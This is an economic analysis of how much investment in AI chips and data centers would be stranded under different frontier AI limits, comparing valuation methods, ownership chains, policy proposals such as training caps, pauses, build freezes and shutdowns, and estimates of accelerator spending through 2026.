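# Estimating the value that limits on frontier AI would strand

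## What stranded value is and how it is measured

A stranded asset is an investment that loses much of its value earlier than its owner planned because a law, a technology or a market has changed. The term is most familiar from energy, where it covers coal plants that close before they have earned back their cost and oil fields that will never be drilled. It also applies to artificial intelligence, where companies are spending very large sums on chips, buildings and power because they expect AI systems to keep getting more capable. A frontier AI limit, meaning a binding rule that stops or slows the development of systems more capable than today's best, would reduce the return on part of that spending. The size of the loss depends on what the owners could still do with their property and on which measure of value the calculation starts from.

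### What the money buys

The central piece of equipment is the accelerator, a chip specialised for AI computation. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Hong explains in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) that a GPU performs many calculations at once, which makes it far better suited to the matrix arithmetic of machine learning than an ordinary processor. An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses these chips and their networking, cooling and electrical equipment. Nvidia puts the total cost at roughly $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt of capacity. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

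*Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), cites a rule of thumb that a quarter of the spending on a new data center goes to the building and three quarters to IT equipment. The split matters for stranded value because a building with a grid connection can house other computers, while an accelerator has few uses besides AI.

Accelerators are broadly used for training, which produces or improves a model, and inference, which runs a finished model for users. The same hardware can generally do both, so a rule against training larger models would rule out only some of a chip's uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Research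 and development took a larger share in 2024, and most of that share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A limit would therefore affect the chips' owner a good deal more if it also covered experiments.

### Who owns what

The company whose name is attached to a data center often owns very little of it, as with OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Baxtel's directory entry *Lancium* lists the company Lancium as owner of the land and the electrical infrastructure, and AEP Texas as the utility. Crusoe, a data center developer, leases land from Lancium and puts up the buildings. To pay for them, Crusoe formed a $15 billion joint venture with the investment manager Blue Owl Capital and a smaller firm, Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025). A group of lenders led by JPMorgan then supplied $7.1 billion for the second phase of construction, four months after the bank had provided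 $2.3 billion for the first, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). The tenant is Oracle, a cloud company (one that rents out computing). Oracle also owns the Nvidia chips that OpenAI uses there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the whole site at $31.2 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing in this way, whereas Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies with very large fleets of their own. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used perhaps 20% to 30% of the capacity running at that time, so a large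 part of the world's AI hardware does not serve those three labs. Much of the direct damage from a limit aimed at AI labs would fall on hardware that other companies own.

Utilities may have to build power lines and plants before a data center opens. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the risk that, if the developer then cancels or uses much less electricity than it announced, the utility will recover the cost from its existing customers. The cost of stranded equipment could therefore fall partly on people who have never invested in AI.

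Lenders are harder to identify. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a separate company owns the data center and borrows against it from private credit funds (lenders that are not banks) and other institutions. The technology company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease. Most of the debt stays off its balance sheet, but it still has to pay the rent.

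Losses can also reach the company that sold the chips. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own a campus in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the chipmaker, has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments. If a limit left OpenAI unable to pay, Nvidia would have to cover part of the bill.

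### The basic formula

For oil and gas, Semieniuk and Holden and their colleagues, in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), describe stranding as a collapse in the profits that investors expect from capital they have already committed. Carried over to AI, the definition gives a subtraction:

stranded value = present value of the asset's cash flows without the limit − present value of its cash flows in the best use the limit permits

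Present value is what a future payment is worth today. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because its owner has to wait for it and may never get it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in one year is worth 91 cents today, and a dollar due in eight years about 47 cents. For a series of yearly payments C₁, C₂ and so on up to year n, at a discount rate r,

present value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

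A hypothetical data center cost its owner $10 billion two years ago. Without a limit, it would bring in $2.25 billion a year after running costs for eight more years. That totals $18 billion, with a present value of $12 billion at a 10% discount rate. Under the limit, its best remaining use, such as inference for a smaller set of customers, would bring in $940 million a year, with a present value of $5 billion. The stranded value is the difference, $7 billion. This figure depends on the discount rate. It would be $8.1 billion at 6%, the rate Semieniuk and Holden's team used for oil and gas, and $5.9 billion at 15%.

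The second term of the formula, the permitted-use value, is the most the owner could get by any lawful route, including selling the asset or scrapping it. If an owner switches off a data center that could still lawfully earn $5 billion, the loss of that $5 billion results from the owner's decision, not the limit, so it does not count as stranded value.

The first term is harder to estimate because once a limit is in force, nobody can observe the world without it. Cohen (1998) met the same problem in *Electric Utilities*, a US Congressional Budget Office primer written when American states were opening their electricity markets to competition. Even an analyst who waits for real market prices must guess what would have happened under the old rules. For AI, the guess has to allow for losses that would have happened without the limit. Developers may finance a data center on the assumption that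 its chips will stay busy for many years, but newer chips may make the site uneconomic before its loans are repaid. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares this with the surplus of telecom fibre in the early 2000s. If the hypothetical data center would have lost $4 billion of its value anyway to better chips or a glut of capacity, that $4 billion should not be counted as stranded by the limit.

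The subtraction can also come out negative. Some old power plants stood to earn more under competition than regulators had allowed them, and Cohen says any national total should subtract those gains. A freeze on new data centers could likewise raise the earnings of existing ones by making them scarce.

### Five yardsticks for one data center

According to Cohen, estimates of what American utilities would lose from competition ranged from $10 billion to $500 billion, with most between $100 billion and $200 billion. Analysts had to forecast electricity prices, which was hard, and they could measure the loss in several competing ways. Anyone valuing a data center faces the same choice of method.

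Historical cost is what the owner paid, here $10 billion. It is easy to document but does not reflect anything that has happened since the purchase.

Book value is an asset's original cost minus depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads that cost over the asset's useful life. If the owner writes off the hypothetical data center in equal amounts over ten years, its book value after two years is $8 billion. If its permitted-use value is $5 billion, the loss is $3 billion. American regulators used a similar method. *Tracking Stranded Costs* (2000), an article in the *Energy Law Journal*, describes stranded investment as net book value minus the plant's market value. Anyone could verify the book value from the utility's records, but establishing the market value took far more work.

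Book value is a weak measure because it depends on the depreciation schedule the owner chooses. With a five-year schedule, book value would be $6 billion and the loss $1 billion for the same chips. The right schedule for AI servers is an open question, since they may have short economic lives when more powerful hardware keeps arriving, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes. Book value can also be far below what a buyer would pay. NCPA, a think tank, found that some of the power plants American utilities auctioned in the late 1990s sold for two to three times book value or more. San Diego Gas & Electric paid off its stranded costs early, mainly with the proceeds of such sales.

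Replacement cost is the price of building the same capacity today. Suppose a $12 billion data center could be rebuilt for $9 billion because chips have become cheaper. An owner who lost it would normally lose at most $9 billion, plus whatever it would have earned during the rebuilding. Replacement cost is a poor guide to losses from a frontier AI limit, because the limit would also stop the owner from using an identical replacement as before.

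The asset's market value is what a well-informed buyer would pay for it. In the example that is $12 billion, which gives a loss of $7 billion. This is the measure that agrees with the formula, because a buyer pays for future cash flows. In practice, though, the price may already be discounted for the risk of a limit, and measuring from it would then understate the loss. If buyers saw a one-in-ten chance of a limit and expected no compensation, a data center selling for $12 billion would be worth about $12.8 billion without that risk.

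The last measure is the loss in the company's market value. Suppose investors expect the owner to build more data centers worth $8 billion more than they cost, in present value, and the owner has borrowed $6 billion. Before the limit, the shares are worth $14 billion, which is $12 billion for the existing data center plus $8 billion for the future ones, minus the debt. After the limit, nobody will build the future ones, and the existing one is worth $5 billion, which is less than the loan. Shareholders lose all $14 billion and lenders lose $1 billion. The total loss of $15 billion is more than twice the $7 billion loss on the data center itself. The extra $8 billion is expectation value, the part of a company's price that rests on investments it has not yet made.

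| Yardstick | Value before the limit | Value under the limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Book value | $8 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Replacement cost | $9 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Market value of the asset | $12 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| Market value of the company, shares plus debt | $20 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |

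Expectation value is probably a large part of the real total. Aldasoro and colleagues observe that the share prices of AI companies imply unusually large future returns, while private lenders charge those companies about the same interest as they charge other borrowers. They suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

A compensation scheme can exclude expectation value through its choice of baseline. In the electricity debate, the Goldwater Institute proposed paying utilities' investors the difference between book value before the reform and the market value of the company's shares afterwards. Investors would not be compensated for losing expected future growth, because book value does not include it. No state had used the method when Cohen wrote.

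### Three totals that public debate runs together

The loss to investors is stranded value summed over every owner in the chain, with each dollar counted once. If OpenAI stops paying rent to Oracle, and Oracle stops paying the owner of the building, who then defaults on a loan, the same lost revenue appears in several sets of accounts. Semieniuk and Holden's team avoided double counting by tracing a single loss of $1.4 trillion from the oil and gas fields to the companies that operate them, then to corporate shareholders, and finally to governments and individuals. The total stayed the same at each stage, but the share held by the rich countries of the OECD rose from 39% at the fields to about 55% among the ultimate owners.

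The compensable loss is the part of that total that a government must pay by law or chooses to pay, and it can be zero. For the invented data center, it might be $3 billion if a government agreed to cover unrecovered book value, or $7 billion if a court ordered full market value. Few governments seem likely to volunteer the $15 billion. Cohen concluded that paying utilities was more a matter of fairness and politics than of economic efficiency. The utilities' claim was strongest where a regulator had told them to make the investment, and weaker where they had chosen it themselves, as with many nuclear plants. Opponents answered that investors had already earned generous returns and had seen the change coming. AI companies mostly chose their own investments, so their claim is closer to the weaker case, although the legal tests are separate.

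The third total is the cost to the economy of AI progress that does not happen, such as treatments that arrive later or never and work that stays slow. This cost falls largely on people who own no AI shares, and a full account would subtract any harm the limit prevented. It can differ widely from the investors' loss. When competition lowered electricity prices, much of the utilities' loss was their customers' gain. In other cases the wider damage is greater than the owners' loss. Semieniuk and Holden's team found that the lost revenue that would have paid oil and gas workers and suppliers was on average four times the lost profit. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when past investment booms ended. Estimating the third total would require forecasting what more capable AI would do, for good and ill. The estimates that follow leave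 it out and cover only the loss to investors and the part of that loss that governments might have to cover.

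## What each kind of limit would leave in use

How much investors would lose depends more on the terms of a limit than on the size of the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips running at the end of 2025 had the computing power of 12 million to 16 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip that serves as a unit for comparing others. The high end of that range is a third above the low end, while a limit could idle anywhere from none of the chips to almost all of them, depending on its terms.

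Most limits fall into four kinds. A training cap forbids training above a set size and lets existing models run. A temporary pause stops frontier development for a stated or expected period, after which some development resumes. A build freeze stops new data centers or chips and leaves existing ones in use. A shutdown requires owners to switch off or destroy their accelerators.

### The proposals behind the four cases

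*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model. The cap is low by current standards, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

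Owners would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, under monitoring. Large data centers could stay in place, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The draft also removes some of the ways an owner might recover money, which lowers the chips' permitted-use value. Any transfer of chips would need approval, which would normally be denied for sales to countries outside the agreement, and reselling parts from scrapped chips would require special permission.

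The draft would also limit chipmakers by restricting research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. It lets the coalition hold yearly production to replacements plus a modest expansion. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, which puts 2025 sales at roughly 13 million. If chips last five years, replacing that fleet would take only about 4 million a year. The research restrictions would benefit owners of existing chips somewhat, because better chips would no longer make theirs obsolete.

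The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario that recommends Plan A, a slower and partly temporary form of restraint. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary US-Chinese pause in frontier research. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, gives more detail. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centers that both can audit. Existing companies would keep training models there and selling access to them, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. Development would speed up in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant humans.

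Plan A slows research on algorithms but lets computing capacity grow, so many owners of chips and data centers might do well under it after a difficult start. Developing the monitoring technology would take one or two years, and what happens to the chips in the meantime matters a great deal to their owners. *A short summary of AI 2040* notes that slower progress on verification would make the plan more expensive. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement proposed the opposite, heavily restricting the supply of computing while algorithms continue to improve. That would cost chipmakers and data center builders far more.

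The length of a pause matters as much as its scope. The hypothetical data center that loses $7 billion under a permanent limit would lose about $2.3 billion in a two-year pause and $5 billion in a five-year one, if its earnings then returned to normal. Those figures are probably too low, because chips age while idle. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey states what would end the treaty itself. If a pause on AI also had no stated conditions for ending, a cautious buyer might price the chips as though the pause were permanent.

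The clearest build freeze is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March. From the day it became law, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center, even one already under construction. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI servers need. Existing sites could keep training and running models of any size. However, the bill does not define upgrading, and if replacing a worn-out chip counted, capacity would shrink as chips failed. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws on safety review, job losses, electricity bills and several other matters, and expressly ended it. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, so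 chipmakers could not easily replace lost American sales with foreign ones.

As a fallback, the MIRI draft requires the owner to power off a site's chips if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) likewise treats powering off as a last resort for governments that do not trust the monitoring.

A second bill could come close to a shutdown for some companies, depending on how regulators read it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, describes a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The bill would also permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Its definition includes systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A regulator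 could plausibly apply that definition to the best models already on sale. The agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, but the summary does not call for the destruction of chips.

These proposals contain little about compensation for investors. The U.S. Senate bill has no compensation clause. Sanders and Casar list penalties, including up to 20 years in prison, but no payments to owners. The MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and research include no payments either, although according to a note, the United States could use eminent domain (the power to take private property for public use in return for payment) to bring chips into monitored sites. Astral Codex Ten describes a dividend for citizens under Plan A and a share of AI wealth for other countries, but does not mention chip owners.

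### Where the computing goes now

Estimating how much capacity a limit would idle requires knowing how much of it is used for work the limit forbids. Few companies publish this. For OpenAI, the starting point is the roughly even split in 2025 between inference and R&D.

Anthropic appears to spend a larger share on development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, draws on the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. According to Gan, paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending. The remainder, up to about 73%, is an upper bound on spending for training and experiments, because it also includes the company's internal use of its models, which is inference. Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much computing was used, because prices differ between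 contracts.

Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab each used roughly half of their parent company's computing at the end of 2025, or about 15% of the world's capacity. Together with the 20% to 30% that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used, that puts the five largest developers at 35% to 45%. If between 50% and 73% of that went to research and training, the work took up about 18% to 33% of the world's AI capacity:

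low estimate: 35% × 50% ≈ 18%

high estimate: 45% × 73% ≈ 33%

This range is based on two companies' spending patterns and a rough guess about two others. It also leaves out smaller developers, some of which train models above the MIRI threshold. Each tenth of the remaining capacity that does such work would add about six percentage points to the total. The share has probably grown since. OpenAI was quadrupling its computing each year while the world total tripled. If Anthropic kept pace, the two companies' combined share of the world total would have grown from between 15% and 20% at the end of 2025 to between 20% and 27% a year later.

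### How much each limit would displace

The MIRI cap would displace most research and training at the large labs, even though it permits smaller runs. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Working together at half their peak speed, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest permitted run, in about ten minutes. To keep even half of them busy with runs of that size, OpenAI would need to start about 70 a day, each with written approval from two governments' inspectors. The draft's research restrictions would also cover many of the experiments. Scher and colleagues allow for exceptions in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, which would give some of the chips other work.

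A cap with a higher threshold and no restrictions on research would displace much less. It would stop only the largest final runs, which use less than half of OpenAI's research computing. If other labs are similar, such a cap would displace less than 9% to 16% of world capacity at first. The figure would probably rise later, because labs run many experiments to prepare for large models they could no longer build.

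A temporary pause could displace up to the same 18% to 33% while it lasted. Plan A's terms might lower that figure, because the AI Futures Project wants to reserve minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research, as Gan explains.

A build freeze would not displace any capacity already in operation. It would first affect chips that buyers have paid for but not yet installed. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, between 4 million and 8 million were probably not yet running. Their owners would need to find space for them in finished buildings, if the law allowed that. The freeze would have a larger effect on growth. If the world's capacity would otherwise triple in a year, a year-long worldwide freeze would prevent two thirds of the capacity that would have existed by the end of that year. Existing data centers would become scarcer in a market where hourly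 GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% by May 2026.

A full shutdown would reach nearly all AI computing. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, write that about 99% of it is in large data centers that owners could easily declare to inspectors.

| Limit | Closest proposal | Operating capacity displaced | Other main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
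| Training cap | Scher and colleagues | 18% to 33%, or less than half that if experiments continue | Chip sales beyond replacement |
| Temporary pause | AI Futures Project | Up to 18% to 33% while it lasts | Delayed earnings from new models |
| Build freeze | U.S. Senate bill | None | Unfinished sites, and 20% to 40% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 |
| Shutdown | Fallback clause in Scher and colleagues | About 99% | Revenue from existing models |

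### Can training chips move to inference?

Displaced chips stand idle only if nobody can use them for anything else. Gan models two extremes for a lab that gives half its computing to capability research and 45% to customers. If customers can use all the computing freed from research, their share rises to 95%. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45% and the freed chips have no customers to serve. These cases are assumptions rather than forecasts, but they mark the ends of the range.

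Hardware built for training is mostly suitable for inference. Training spreads one model over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so it needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, take up about 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would have memory left over. An owner who converted a training site to inference would keep the use of the chips but waste some expensive networking.

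Monitoring could make the converted site less productive. The MIRI draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, so that a site could run models but not train them. It would also let inspectors cap the speed of the chips, which would reduce the income from inference. The monitoring equipment looks cheap by comparison, at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of a new data center according to Rodriguez and Cox.

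Large sites have already changed users. xAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal is good evidence that one lab can use another's hardware, but weaker evidence that the hardware would stay in use under a training cap, because Anthropic could use the chips for training as well. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers. It also warns in the filing that changed needs could leave it with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits it poorly. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but a training cap is the sort of change that this one covers.

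It is harder to say whether customers would want that much more of today's models. Recent growth suggests that many would. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI links the surge in demand to coding and other tasks that models carry out as agents. A cap would also protect existing models from better rivals. But much of the recent growth followed improvements in the models, which a cap would slow or stop. The MIRI draft's limit on further training would also make it hard to keep old models up to date. Rodriguez and Cox report that AI frozen at today's level would still transform society on the scale of the internet over 20 years. That forecast comes from people who favour a slowdown, and even if it is right, 20 years is much longer than the working life of a chip.

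More supply would also push prices down. Suppose all the chips that now do research and training for the five largest developers moved to inference, and that all other AI capacity already competes in the same market. Supply would rise by 22% to 49%. The effect on price depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If supply grows by a fraction g and the elasticity e is constant,

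new price ÷ old price = (1 + g)^(−1/e)

Gan cites estimates of just above one for the short-run elasticity of demand for tokens, the units of text in which AI companies sell inference. At an elasticity of exactly one, the price would fall by 18% to 33% and total revenue would not change. The converted chips would take their revenue from chips already doing inference, so part of the loss would fall on owners who have never housed a frontier training run. Profits would fall by a larger percentage than prices, because electricity and staff would cost the same.

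Buyers may respond more strongly to lower prices over a longer period. At an elasticity of two, the price would fall by only 9% to 18%, and total revenue would rise. But the calculation could also be too optimistic, because much of the world's AI capacity runs recommendation systems and other software that does not compete with chatbots or coding agents. If only a lab's own customers could use its spare chips, a lab that went from using half its chips for inference to using all of them would double its supply, and at an elasticity of one its price would halve.

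Judging by its recent history, the market could absorb the extra supply. World capacity tripled in 2025, and rental prices still rose in the following months. At that rate of growth, the industry adds 22% to 49% to its capacity in roughly two to four and a half months. If demand for existing models kept growing at close to its recent pace, the surplus from converted chips would soon disappear. Owners would be in greater danger if new chips kept arriving under existing orders after demand from training had stopped and while demand from customers was growing more slowly. A cap that also restricted chip production would protect rental income better, but chipmakers would bear more of the loss.

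### Why a limit that covers inference costs more

All of these adjustments depend on permission to run existing models. Without it, the hypothetical data center with $5 billion of permitted-use value would lose most of its $12 billion value, keeping only what the building, the grid connection and the scrapped chips could be sold for.

A ban on inference would also take away the labs' income. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue and $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If Gan's upper figure of 38% applies to that expense, serving paying customers cost at most $3.4 billion. A training cap would let Anthropic keep its customers and cut much of the other $5.5 billion, as far as its contracts allow. A ban on inference would end the revenue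 but leave any fixed payments for computing.

Regulators could also limit inference more narrowly, by banning the most capable models and letting data centers run approved, weaker ones. If the ban on superintelligence applied to the best models now on sale, the five largest developers, which hold 35% to 45% of world capacity, might have to find new uses for most of their share, including the part that now serves customers. They could offer older models, but so could everyone else, and many weaker models are free to download.

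Enforcement would also cost more. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that inspectors can concentrate on large sites, but running one takes only a few, so a limit on inference has to cover much smaller clusters. Inspectors would also need to check what the chips are doing, either to detect forbidden tasks or to confirm that only approved models are running. Barnett points out that deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because no government could easily prove to another that it had destroyed every copy. If governments could not agree on monitoring they trusted, powering off the chips might be the only arrangement they would all accept.

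Scher and colleagues would leave inference unrestricted because, as of August 2025, they did not think existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. That judgment may already be out of date. Coding agents spread rapidly in early 2026, and Barnett says governments would have to control the use of models that can substantially speed up AI research. The longer governments wait to impose a limit, the more likely it is that the limit will have to cover some inference as well as training.

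## Accelerators and data centers

A limit on frontier AI, whether it covers only training or also inference, would first affect equipment that companies have already paid for. By the end of 2026, the world's AI data centers will have cost their owners about $1.6 trillion, more than half of it spent that year, and roughly $1.3 trillion will remain after depreciation. Because the equipment is so new, the possible loss is large, and the disputed lifespan of AI chips changes it less than one might expect.

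### What a gigawatt costs

Published estimates of data center costs range from under $40 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, partly because some count only the power that reaches the servers and others count the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. A site's total power is about 1.3 times its server power because of cooling and other overheads, so the cost per gigawatt of total power is closer to $30 billion. A newer model in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year in running costs. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects costs of up to $47 billion with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47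 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The calculations below use $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

The accelerators make up a little under half of that. Nvidia's B200, its best-selling AI chip of 2025, has a rated power of 1,200 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Excluding overheads, each chip needs about 1,850 watts of server power, so a gigawatt of server power supports around 540,000 chips. At $37,000 each, they cost $20 billion. The other $10 billion of IT spending goes to networking, storage and the rest of the servers.

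*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* describes a breakdown by the brokerage Bernstein that helps divide the remaining $14 billion. Bernstein's total is only $30 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt. Electrical and mechanical systems take close to a third of that, or roughly $10 billion, including about 6% of the total for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for backup power supplies. The building, the land and smaller items account for the rest of the $14 billion, about $4 billion.

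| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Approximate cost | Working life | Value under a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $20 billion | Two to six years, disputed | Scrap |
| Networking and other IT | $10 billion | About five years | Some resale |
| Electrical equipment and cooling | $10 billion | 15 years or more | Most of it, if another user wants the site |
| Building, land and the rest | $4 billion | Decades; land does not wear out | Most of it |

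The lives in the table are approximate. Epoch AI's cost model charges 24% of the cost of servers and networking, and 13% of the cost of the facility, to each year of use. At a 10% discount rate, those charges imply lives of between five and six years for the equipment and about 15 years for the facility.

The long-lived parts should keep much of their value under a limit because other businesses also want buildings with a large electricity supply. A new US data center takes about two years to go from approval to running chips, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual price of electricity to open a year sooner. A company that takes over a finished site with a working grid connection avoids the whole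 wait.

However, AI developers are the main reason that powered sites are scarce. A shutdown would remove their demand and put tens of gigawatts on the market at once, far more than ordinary cloud companies could quickly use. The estimates below therefore assume that the facilities would keep between half and four fifths of their remaining value. Accelerators have no comparable second market. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already warns investors that a downturn could leave it with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

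### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips of each type the main designers sold each quarter, and at what average price. These estimates imply purchases of about $10 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023 and $108 billion in 2024. The total for 2025 is $154 billion, but the data for Nvidia and Google stop around the end of October. If sales continued at the same pace for the missing weeks, the full-year total would be about $190 billion.

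There is no equivalent total for 2026 yet, but two pieces of evidence bound it. One is Nvidia's revenue. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor dcahn gets his $1.5 trillion by multiplying Nvidia's projected data center revenue by four, which implies a projection of about $375 billion a year by the fourth quarter. Computing products make up 80% to 85% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and Nvidia took about 77% of the world's spending on AI chips in the third quarter of 2025. If both proportions still hold, the world will end 2026 buying AI chips at a rate of $400 billion a year. It started the year at a little over $200 billion, so the total for the year would be about $300 billion.

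The second estimate comes from the amount of computing power sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the price per unit of computing power had stayed the same, that growth would bring 2026 purchases to $475 billion. Prices have probably fallen, so this is probably an upper limit. But Google's purchases have grown faster than the first method allows for. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, worth around $9 billion at the 2025 price of the newest model, compared with $3.6 billion of TPUs a year earlier. The midpoint of the two estimates, $390 billion, is a reasonable working figure.

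To find what remains of these purchases, each year's spending is multiplied by the share of the chips' life still to come:

remaining value = sum over purchase years of: cost × (1 − age ÷ life)

Chips past the end of their life count as zero. Ages are calculated as of the end of 2026, assuming that each year's chips arrived, on average, in the middle of the year.

| Year bought | Cost of chips | Left if they last 3 years | Left if they last 5 years | Left if they last 6 years |
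|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10 billion | $0 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 2023 | $32 billion | $0 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| 2024 | $108 billion | $18 billion | $54 billion | $63 billion |
| 2025 | $190 billion | $95 billion | $133 billion | $143 billion |
| 2026 | $390 billion | $325 billion | $351 billion | $358 billion |
| Total | $730 billion | $438 billion | $549 billion | $579 billion |

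The average dollar of this spending is about 15 months old. Doubling the assumed life from three to six years raises the total by only a third, because most of the chips are early in their lives whichever life is assumed.

In the one-gigawatt breakdown, every $20 billion of chips comes with $10 billion of other IT equipment and $14 billion of facilities. At the same proportions, $730 billion of chips implies about $1.6 trillion of data centers. If all the IT equipment lasts five years and the facilities last 15, the remaining value would be $823 billion for the equipment and $469 billion for the facilities, about $1.3 trillion in total. Uncertainty about 2026 purchases affects this total more than uncertainty about lifetimes does. With $300 billion of purchases the total would be $1.1 trillion, and with $475 billion it would be $1.5 trillion.

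This method probably understates the cost of sites that use cheaper chips. A TPU costs Google about a third as much as a B200 costs Nvidia's customers, but it needs nearly as much power, cooling and building space. Epoch AI also leaves out some smaller chip designers, and its figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024.

### Checking against company accounts

Capital spending by the big technology companies provides a separate estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent $1.1 trillion since 2023 and expect to spend $745 billion in 2026. The first figure already includes spending from the earlier part of 2026. If that is about half of the $745 billion, the four companies will have spent about $1.5 trillion by the end of the year.

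Capital spending plans have grown through 2026. In March, *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, put the year's total at about $700 billion for five companies, the same four plus Oracle. Alphabet has since raised its plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, with about 60% going to servers, according to S&P Global (2026).

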